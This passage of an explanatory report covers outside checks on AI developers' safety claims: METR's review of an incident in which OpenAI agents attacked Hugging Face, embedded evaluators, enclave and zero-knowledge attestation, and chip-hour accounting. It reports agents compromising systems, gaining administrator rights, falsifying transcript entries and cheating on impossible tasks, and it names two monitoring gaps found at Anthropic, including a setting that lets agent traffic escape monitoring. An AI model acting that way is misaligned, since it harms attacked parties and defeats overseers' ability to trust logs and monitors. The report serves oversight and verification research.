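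The extra days changed which records the evaluators saw. At first, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The evaluators pointed out that this left gaps. For the last visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, found with a simple search for every agent that had used the main message board where the agents coordinated. Selecting transcripts this way leaves the developer much less room to choose what outsiders see.

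The evaluators then tested how complete the larger set was by drawing 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95 percent of the activity on the board, but because of gaps within transcripts, they had records of only a bit over 90 percent. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger conclusion, since even a perfect match would be consistent with 3 percent of the messages coming from agents outside the set. The message records used in the test, like the transcripts, also came from OpenAI.

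Agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments. OpenAI collected the message records after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored them. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages but couldn't rule it out. Evaluators who examine logs usually have to worry that the developer changed them, but here the models under test could have changed them too.

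Nobody could have read all the material in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. A transcript of two million tokens holds roughly 1.5 million words, which a person would need about 100 hours to read. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 65 working years.

METR therefore left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, although copies of Sol made up about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. Sol missed a large amount of data for one draft chart, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR didn't catch Sol lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed if it had. Using another developer's model might have avoided this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its confidential records.

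METR took no fee from OpenAI but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI also limited how fast the evaluators could run its models, and raised the limit tenfold over the three visits at their request.

### What OpenAI left out of scope

The outside investigators examined part of the incident closely, but their terms excluded two matters that OpenAI disclosed at Black Hat, a security conference. OpenAI said there that its agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and had continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The terms also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour arose in training, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. Readers must rely on OpenAI's own account for everything the investigators did not examine.

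The agreement listed seven questions. OpenAI had asked for one of them, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour. METR found that it had, because many of the tasks were impossible and agents with an impossible task looked for ways to cheat. The question was reasonable, and the answer is useful to anyone who designs tests. But a developer that helps choose the questions can steer an investigation towards causes that reflect less badly on it, even if every answer is honest.

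The evaluators also couldn't run the internal research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers had no access either. The evaluators interviewed nine researchers and could request data, but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had only OpenAI's assurance for several claims, including that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing important had happened between 26 June and 6 July. Their report marks such claims with phrases like "OpenAI stated", so readers can tell which ones METR didn't check itself.

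Agreement between the two August reports is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent, because METR worked from OpenAI's records and OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's findings. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before it was published, and checking it was not part of METR's job.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. For example, it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than a hundred. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything that mattered to METR's conclusions. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing of this kind, apart from omissions noted in the text. A statement like this prevents the developer from hiding that something important is missing, though it doesn't restore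 the missing material.

METR knew that its conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and it admits that this influenced its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. Changing who pays the evaluator, as in Gujarat, would not remove this pressure, because METR was worried about losing access, not income.

In July, METR had described a fuller investigation that would trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fixes addressed the causes. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

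### Two pledges and three dismissals

In an earlier, longer stay in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. Charnock and colleagues describe two of the flaws the employee found: changing a single setting could make an agent's traffic escape monitoring, and the monitors missed work that agents had delegated to other agents. METR thought the first flaw would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

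Flaws like these can make an accurate self-report misleading. Anthropic has reported that its monitors catch more than 80 percent of the misbehaviour in its tests, but monitors can't catch misbehaviour in traffic they don't cover. If they covered 70 percent of agents' traffic and caught 80 percent of the misbehaviour in it, they would catch only 56 percent overall, assuming misbehaviour was equally common in the rest.

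In his September essay on pacing AI development, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, with desks in its offices, company laptops and access close to that of its own risk assessment staff. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of these principles gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay keeps attackers from exploiting a flaw before it is fixed, but it leaves the public relying on a faulty safeguard without knowing it.

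Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by Mowshowitz, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that cited people familiar with the matter, who said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, but had not told him what he did wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which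 he denied. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers wrote in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It added that it was still committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

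Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and says it generally keeps employment matters private. The dismissals could make later investigations harder whoever is right. Evaluators learn about unreported tests partly from staff, and employees who don't know which conversations might get them fired will say less. Written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator would protect both the employees and the developer's secrets.

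### The first contracts

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees got company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic may remove limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of how its models are built. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may describe what Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removals were justified.

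Anthropic plans three tiers of outside evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information than METR but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's permission. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. A favourable review from the lowest tier deserves more caution, even if the reviewer is honest, because readers can't tell whether Anthropic held back unfavourable ones.

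Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a developer. He points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and predicts that the METR team will spend most of its time keeping up with the volume of internal documents.

How much this matters depends on how common the problem is. Suppose a small team can carefully read 300 randomly chosen records out of a million. If 1 percent of the records show a fault, the team has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only ten records in the million show a fault, the chance falls to 0.3 percent. Six people can therefore find a widespread weakness in monitoring but could easily miss a single suppressed test, unless an employee tells them where to look.

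The first published results suggest that an evaluator with close access can still disagree with its host. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for faster AI research, contrary to Anthropic's August statement. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the review. This right was broader than the one it announced in October, so METR was probably working under older terms.

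OpenAI announced its own contracts on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work of the four assessors:

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to help find faults and improve alignment |
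| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |

OpenAI says assessors will get internal models, source code, training data and discussions with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said this fell far short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

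OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Assessors can also ask to speak to other employees, or ask OpenAI for a formal statement about something they have heard informally. Such a statement is useful because OpenAI would be answerable if it proved false. But a worried employee may not speak up if the assessor has to tell the company first.

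In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which asks for less, and did not mention Altman's commitment. The assessors had not yet reported when OpenAI announced the contracts.

### What different kinds of access can establish

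The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessments by purpose. In a confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own work, which may mean rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods, or examining whether its results support its conclusion that a model is safe. In a robustness assessment, they apply their own methods, which can include attacks on the safeguards. In supplementation, they lend the developer expertise or staff, which does little to check its claims. Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks closest to supplementation because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings.

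The Forum acknowledges that these methods have limits. Reviewing a test's methodology can't catch mistakes that occur only when the test runs, and internal documents describe how a system should work, which may differ from how it does work. The developer also decides when and how deeply to involve outsiders. None of these methods is designed to find tests that the developer didn't mention.

Brundage and colleagues instead grade audits by how much confidence they justify. The lowest of their four assurance levels is a time-limited audit of particular systems. Higher levels require more time and access and rely less on trust. The highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. METR's six days at OpenAI would rank low on this scale because the visit was short and OpenAI selected the records.

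Charnock and colleagues set out the most detailed plan for embedded evaluation. At a minimum, evaluators would examine how the developer monitors its own agents, what restricts those agents when monitoring fails, and whether its models pursue the aims the developer intended. Evaluators would have the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work, and the developer would have to explain any refusal. They could then compare, for example, a written policy with an engineer's account and with what the system does. A mismatch may point to something the developer left out.

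In this plan, evaluators stay permanently and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer can remove sensitive information but not findings that are just embarrassing. A named senior employee has to respond to the findings, and serious unresolved concerns go to the board and eventually to a government body. Charnock and colleagues prefer this to occasional reviews, partly because developers may commission those when they expect good results. Surprise visits would be harder for developers to prepare for, but evaluators would still need vetting, laptops and supervision, which take time to arrange.

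Developers worry that evaluators will leak their secrets. An evaluator in the office can overhear conversations and see systems unrelated to the review. Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site work is in some ways safer than remote testing, because evaluators can use company devices and leave their notes behind, and no one has to send access credentials over the internet. Employees also know more secrets than evaluators, and may be able to move straight to a competitor.

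Legal risk is harder to remove. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and courts could demand an evaluator's findings in the same way. A developer that invites evaluators in may therefore create evidence against itself. If embedded evaluation remains voluntary, the most open developers will bear most of this risk.

Evaluators may also hope for a job at the company they examine, or take what they have learned to a rival. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before evaluators can join either. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. But few people can do AI evaluations, and a long wait might drive some of them away. Rotating evaluators between developers would keep them from growing too close to their hosts, but they would have to learn a new company's systems each time.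 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold equity in the developer, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods.

An agreement could make developers more willing to take part by letting them block publication of the findings, as long as the evaluator still announces that a review took place. Charnock and colleagues see this as a serious loss of transparency. But in Dye's model, developers can hide bad results because readers can't be sure a review took place. The announcement would remove that doubt, so readers could treat unpublished findings as bad news unless the developer had a believable reason for secrecy.

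The next table gives estimates of how well outside evaluators can answer the five questions about a self-report with each kind of access. The ratings are inferred from these designs and from METR's experience, not measured.

| Kind of access | Existence | Accuracy | Identity | Completeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents only | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Outsiders' own tests through the developer's servers | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
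| Test logs, methods and internal documents | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | No | Mostly |
| Short visit with an agreed scope | Within the scope | Within the scope | Partly | Partly, within the scope | Partly |
| Continuous employee-level access | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Mostly |
| Inspection of the whole company, built to withstand deception | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |

Outsiders who run their own tests can show that a reported score is implausible, but not that the developer ran the test it describes. No amount of access lets an evaluator fully confirm that a test is valid, because a model may behave differently in tests than in use.

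### Inspectors for the whole company

Embedded evaluators usually examine particular models or safeguards. A resident inspectorate would cover the whole company, including security, training, and models that the developer never plans to release. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wills for the idea of a permanent presence at AI developers, and compare it with US nuclear power and banking. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and a US banking regulator keeps staff permanently at the largest banks.

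Inspectors with access to the whole company can look for omitted tests. Suppose a developer's records show 10,000 hours of chip time spent on testing a model, and the tests in its system card account for 7,000. The inspectors can ask what the other 3,000 hours were for, then check the answer against job logs and with the staff who ran the jobs. Much of the difference may be failed runs and debugging, so a gap doesn't prove that the developer hid anything. A developer could also hide tests by recording them as ordinary research, which could leave no gap. To rule that out, inspectors would have to account for all the company's computing power, and METR has found that developers vary in how thoroughly they track it.

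Inspection on this scale would need far more qualified people than evaluators now have. Long stays could also make inspectors sympathetic to their hosts, so Charnock et al. suggest that the inspectors' off-site colleagues review the findings periodically. Government inspectors at banks and nuclear plants have legal authority, but a developer that volunteered for inspection could end it when the findings became inconvenient.

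Even resident inspectors would find it hard to prove to others which model they had examined. They could watch a test and copy its result, but customers and rival signatories would still need evidence that the developer was serving the same model a month later.

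## Attested evaluations: proving which model was tested and what it scored

Cryptography and secure chips can give outsiders evidence that a developer is still serving the model an evaluator tested, without revealing the weights.

### Hashes and commitments

A cryptographic hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight in a model gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to recover a model from its hash. A developer can therefore identify one exact set of weights by publishing its hash, without revealing anything useful about the weights.

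Publishing a hash is a simple form of commitment, a way to fix a choice now and let others check it later. An evaluator can commit to its test questions this way, but anyone who can guess the file can confirm the guess by hashing it. If the evaluator will use one of ten known tests, the developer could hash all ten and see which one matches. To prevent this, the evaluator adds a long random number to the file before hashing it, then reveals the file and the number after the test.

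If the developer commits to a hash of the model before it sees the questions, it can't train the model on them without changing the hash. Similarly, an evaluator that commits to the questions before seeing the model's answers can't swap in easier or harder questions.

A hash of the weights doesn't cover safeguards or hidden instructions, which also affect a model's behaviour. If these change, a model with the same weights might refuse dangerous requests in the test and answer them a week later. The developer therefore has to commit to a hash of the safeguards and instructions as well. Even a harmless update changes the hash, so a developer that updates its model every week needs either a weekly evaluation or a rule about which changes are too small to require a new one.

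### One evaluation inside a sealed processor

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation in which the developer and the evaluator don't have to trust each other. It runs in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the machine's owner. The hardware holds a secret key and uses it to sign attestations, statements that a given program ran on given inputs and produced a given output. Anyone can check the signature with the hardware maker's public key.

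An evaluation has five steps:

1. The evaluator agrees on the test's code and questions with a regulator.
2. The enclave starts up from published software and creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. It signs an attestation that covers the software and the public key.
3. The developer and the evaluator check the signature and compare the software with the published version. The developer then encrypts its weights, and the evaluator its test, so that only this enclave can read them.
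4. The enclave decrypts and hashes both, runs the test, and releases only the overall score.
5. The enclave signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes it in a public log.

When the developer later offers the model to customers, it loads the weights into another enclave. That enclave fetches the signed statement from the log, hashes the weights, and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the statement. Each reply to a customer comes with a signature that links it to the tested model and its score.

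The design answers three of the five questions about a self-report: whether the test ran, what score the agreed code produced, and which model it tested. It also keeps the test questions secret from the developer, which an evaluator can't do when it sends them to the developer's servers.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their enclave had no graphics processor (GPU) and little memory, so they used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights compressed to 4 bits each. It produced 1.8 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU.

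The paper's summary gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but its price table implies a ratio of about 48, with the enclave at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the GPU at $0.12. The 21.7 figure is the ratio for an ordinary processor without the enclave, and adding the enclave multiplies that cost by another 2.2.

Most of this overhead comes from the lack of a GPU, and newer hardware should remove much of it. Nvidia's H100 GPU has its own secure mode. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements in which that mode reduced output by 2.9 percent when the chip served 64 requests at once and by 15.4 percent when it served one. But a leading model needs many such chips working together, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that secure mode didn't yet work across several GPUs.

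Compressing a model also changes its hash, so the enclave can do the compressing itself and sign a statement that links the two hashes. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that this lets a developer deploy the full model based on a test of the compressed one. But on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, the compressed model scored 51.4 percent and the full model 58.9. The signature would prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two were equally capable. In a test of dangerous abilities, a gap like this would make the full model look safer than it is.

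Everyone who relies on the result has to trust the hardware maker, in this case AWS. Its parent company, Amazon, trains AI models and signed the White House commitments, so a rival signatory would have to trust a competitor. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same evaluation on several makers' hardware and letting each party choose which signature to trust. But the weights and questions would then be in several enclaves, and a flaw in any one could leak both.

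Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into enclaves. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced government. A developer that owns the machine has unlimited time to attack it unobserved, and could sign any score it liked if it extracted the signing key. Running the evaluation on a machine in someone else's custody would be safer.

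### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. It lets a checker confirm that a calculation is correct without learning the secret numbers used in it, such as a model's weights.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Running a language model mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that two tables with 4,096 rows and columns multiply to give a third. Redoing the work by the usual method takes about 69 billion multiplications. But a checker can multiply both sides of the equation by the same random column of numbers and compare the results, which takes only about 50 million. If the claim is false, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Modern proof systems build on the same principle, but the checker sees only a commitment to the weights, and the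 developer adds random numbers to hide the rest.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies zero-knowledge proofs to evaluations. The developer proves that the model produced each answer and publishes the proofs with a hash of the model's weights. The developer can also prove the total score without revealing the answers. A customer who later doubts which model wrote a reply can challenge the developer to prove that a model with the same hash could have produced it.

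The largest language model tested had only 250,000 parameters, and proving a single run of it took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes). At that speed, proving 500 one-token answers one after another would take about 16 days.

Researchers have since made proofs work for models more than a million times larger. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve can prove that a reply came from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. It processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100, and checking a proof takes 17 seconds without a GPU. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026)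 reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. At 110 tokens a second, FlashProve would process that many in about nine seconds.

Other projects make different compromises. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves complete replies from 32-billion-parameter models, with texts of up to 16,384 tokens. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) handled a 70-billion-parameter model by proving only five of the 163 parts of the calculation, three of them chosen at random. This would catch a developer that replaced the whole model but usually miss one that tampered with a single part. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, for comparison.

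| System | Parameters | Longest text (tokens) | Proving time, as a multiple of running the model | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 2,048 | 249 to 341 | Yes |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | 70 billion | 8 | Not comparable | No |
| Sable | 32 billion | 16,384 | 41 to 50 | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | 1,024 | 72 to 94 | Yes |

The multiples are only a rough guide because each project compared its proofs with a different way of running the model. Solberg also gives a price of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, which implies renting the GPU for about $2.50 an hour. If an H100 rented at the same rate, FlashProve would need about 0.6 cents of GPU time for a 1,024-token request, less than half of Solberg's price per token.

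Short tests are therefore already practical to prove. FlashProve would take about 78 minutes on one H100 to prove a test of 500 multiple-choice questions at 1,024 tokens each. Long tasks are still impractical. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left transcripts of millions of tokens, and neither Sable nor FlashProve has proved a text nearly that long.

Some claims about proving speed are themselves self-reported. The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens a second with a different model but hasn't published its code, according to Infobae. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* adds that Attestable's announcement doesn't name its proof system, so outsiders can't inspect the company's security claims.

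### The proved model and the served model

Sable and FlashProve produce proofs for a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. Developers normally serve models with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step, so the results can vary slightly with the chip and the order of operations. A tiny difference can change one token, and the model then generates every later token from different text.

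Solberg reports that Anthropic found FlashProve's whole-number model chose a different next token from the 16-bit version at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. If each token had an independent 6.8 percent chance of differing, two 100-token replies would match completely less than 0.1 percent of the time. It is therefore unsurprising that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's first choice at every token, as Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*.

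A developer could solve this by serving the whole-number version to everyone. The loss of quality may be acceptable, since Solberg's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU. If the developer doesn't do this, the checker has to accept replies that nearly match, which gives a dishonest developer room to substitute a similar model.

Song proposes that developers commit to the model exactly as they serve it, then prove that a random sample of its calculations is correct to within normal rounding error. But under the default settings, a developer could skip just under half of the calculations in every reply and still pass. Song's fullest demonstration used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and proving a reply took about 100 times as long as generating it.

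At that overhead, proving one reply in a hundred would take about as much computing as serving all hundred. That may be enough, because a developer that doesn't know which replies it will have to prove can't safely cheat on many of them. The developer must commit to the details of every reply before anyone chooses the sample. Otherwise, it could run the tested model only for the chosen replies.

Proofs also protect less of the evaluator's material than enclaves do, because the developer has to run the model to produce the proof and so sees the questions. An enclave is better for a secret test of biological weapons knowledge, but when the benchmark is public, a proof avoids having to trust Amazon or Nvidia.

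### What a valid proof leaves open

An enclave or a proof can show beyond reasonable doubt that model A scored 0 of 20 on test B, but not that test B was a good test. South and colleagues concede that an attestation "is only as useful as the evaluation itself". The signature is still valid if the score is low because the elicitation was weak or because the developer trained the model to fail.

Attestation can help outsiders judge the test, though. The signed statement includes a hash of the test code, so if the evaluator later publishes the code, readers can check that it matches and see which prompts, tools and time limits the test used. The developer then can't exaggerate how hard the evaluator tried.

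Attestation is even less useful for checking that a developer's report is complete, because a signature can't show that nothing was left out. In the enclave design, the evaluator must supply its encrypted test for every run, so it can count the runs and notice if one is missing from the log. But it can't detect similar tests that the developer ran on its own chips, or a stronger model whose hash the developer never published.

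### Accounting for chip-hours

Hidden models and hidden tests have to run on chips, so a record of what every chip did would help detect them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a checker has to confirm both that the declared uses of computing power are accurate and that there were no undeclared uses, whether in known or hidden data centres.

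Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips. In a 30-day month they provide 7.2 million chip-hours. The developer records what each chip did in each hour and publishes a hash of the whole record, so that it can't edit the record later. The checker then picks entries at random and tests whether they are true, for example by rerunning part of the recorded job and comparing the results. If a share q of the entries is false, the chance that n checks find at least one is

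P = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

This is the same calculation as for a model that fails every attempt at a task, so a 95 percent chance of finding a false entry again takes about 3/q checks:

| Share of chip-hours misreported | Chip-hours in this example | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 360,000 | about 60 |
| 1% | 72,000 | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 7,200 | about 3,000 |
| 0.011% | 800 | about 27,000 |

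The size of the data centre hardly matters, so 60 checks would work about as well for a million chips as for 10,000. Random checks can therefore find a large secret training run with little effort, but finding a secret test takes far more checks. The last row of the table represents a test made up of 200 attempts at a task, each lasting half an hour on eight chips. The checker would have to examine about 27,000 entries to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

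The calculation assumes that the checker has a complete list of chips. If the developer keeps another 2,000 in an undeclared building, no number of checks on the 10,000 listed chips will reveal them. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips.

It also assumes that each check is reliable. If a check detects a false entry only half the time, the checker needs twice as many checks. Rerunning a job shows that the recorded program gives the recorded output, but a hidden test recorded as customer traffic would still pass. The checker therefore also has to look at what the program was doing, which means seeing some of the developer's most sensitive material. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning jobs in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, but call such a facility "a tall order".

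The checker can rule out a large violation without accounting for every chip-hour. If verified records cover 6.9 million of the month's 7.2 million chip-hours, the remaining 300,000 are too few for a training run that needs 2 million, although a developer that hid 300,000 every month could finish such a run in seven months. A developer might also claim that a job took twice as long as it did and use the spare time for something else. To catch this, Baker and colleagues propose that the checker estimate how long an efficient version of the job should take and compare the estimate with sensor readings, such as the data centre's power use.

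### From working code to proposals

Some of these tools are already in everyday use. Software companies publish hashes of their files, and Baker and colleagues say that some of the security features on-chip verification would need are common. They also consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews nearly ready, because these need no new technology. How well they work, though, depends on whether accomplices keep quiet.

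Attested evaluations exist only as research prototypes. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions in secure hardware to be available soon, and Schnabl and colleagues had built one by June 2025. But they tested a small model. Nobody appears to have run the whole process on a leading developer's best model, from a secret test to a signed score and a check on the model in service. FlashProve has handled a much larger model, but Anthropic describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact and, according to Ticong, has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services.

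Accounting for chip-hours across a whole company is still a proposal. Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of device for doing this: sensors that measure power use and network taps that read the data passing between chips. Developers could add some versions to existing chips, but Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies they reviewed have yet to be built or stress-tested, and that the ones on or around chips can probably be evaded until research advances. Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the approaches they reviewed need years of work, although one design for a secure processor beside each AI chip might take less than two years.

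Both reviews address governments trying to catch other governments that could spend heavily on cheating. Weaker tools might be enough for a voluntary agreement among companies, because a company that tampered with its chips would need many employees to keep quiet. Scher and Thiergart also point out that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors can already count chips and install cameras.

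Developers could also start by publishing hashes of the tested weights and safeguards in a system card, which would take almost no effort and reveal no secrets. The hashes wouldn't prove the score, but an inspector who later visited the developer could hash the files on its servers and check whether they matched the published ones.

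## The White House accord of 2026: a voluntary promise beside laws against false reports

Hashes and inspectors help outsiders only if developers agree to them or the law requires them. On 29 September 2026, six companies voluntarily promised President Trump that they would have their safety controls checked. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, although both companies had signed the 2023 commitments.

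The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers today's AI models. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

### Four layers of control

The accord fits on one page, most of which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around hacking and biological and chemical threats.
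2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The companies also agree to meet regularly to set standards.

The outside auditor's task is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", which is narrower than checking a self-report. An auditor could confirm that a developer's monitoring software runs properly without checking the scores in a system card or asking about tests the developer left out. The phrase also makes the developer's intentions the standard. If a developer designed its monitors to cover 70 percent of its agents' traffic, they would be operating as intended even though they missed the other 30 percent.

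According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the accord doesn't define an independent auditor, set qualifications or methods, or specify how the board committee should respond to a serious finding. No agency supervises the companies, and a company that ignores the accord faces no penalty. The signed text sets no deadlines and doesn't require the companies to publish the audits. In this last respect the accord is weaker than the 2023 commitments, in which companies at least promised public reports.

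The same analysis also makes a reasonable case for the accord. Banks and listed companies already have outsiders test their controls, because managers shouldn't be the only judges of their own work. A general duty to have effective controls may stay useful longer than a rule prescribing particular safeguards, because the technology changes quickly. A board committee can hear about a risk that executives would prefer to ignore before a profitable launch. The accord might also lead to binding rules, since its text suggests that writing the four steps into law may eventually make sense. In the meantime, it commits xAI, which has released models without safety reports, to the same outside checks as its rivals.

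Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the main objection is that a company loses nothing under it by hiring a lenient auditor or shelving an unfavorable audit. Each company presumably picks and pays its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the reform there. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that commentators have questioned how strict and clear the controls are, and that the controls don't appear to apply to the rest of the industry.

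### Dates, but few audits

The signatories met Trump's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on the first deadlines. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, when the companies will also have announced a process for putting their internal controls in place. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

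Two months after the signing, the signatories had mainly agreed on when to start. Meeting the first deadline requires little change from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had already arranged for outside evaluators to work with them. It would be a bigger change for the other four.

The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, which is an odd order. During that month, an auditor can apply only the company's own standards. It could help write better ones, but it would later be judging its own work.

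### When a voluntary claim becomes deceptive

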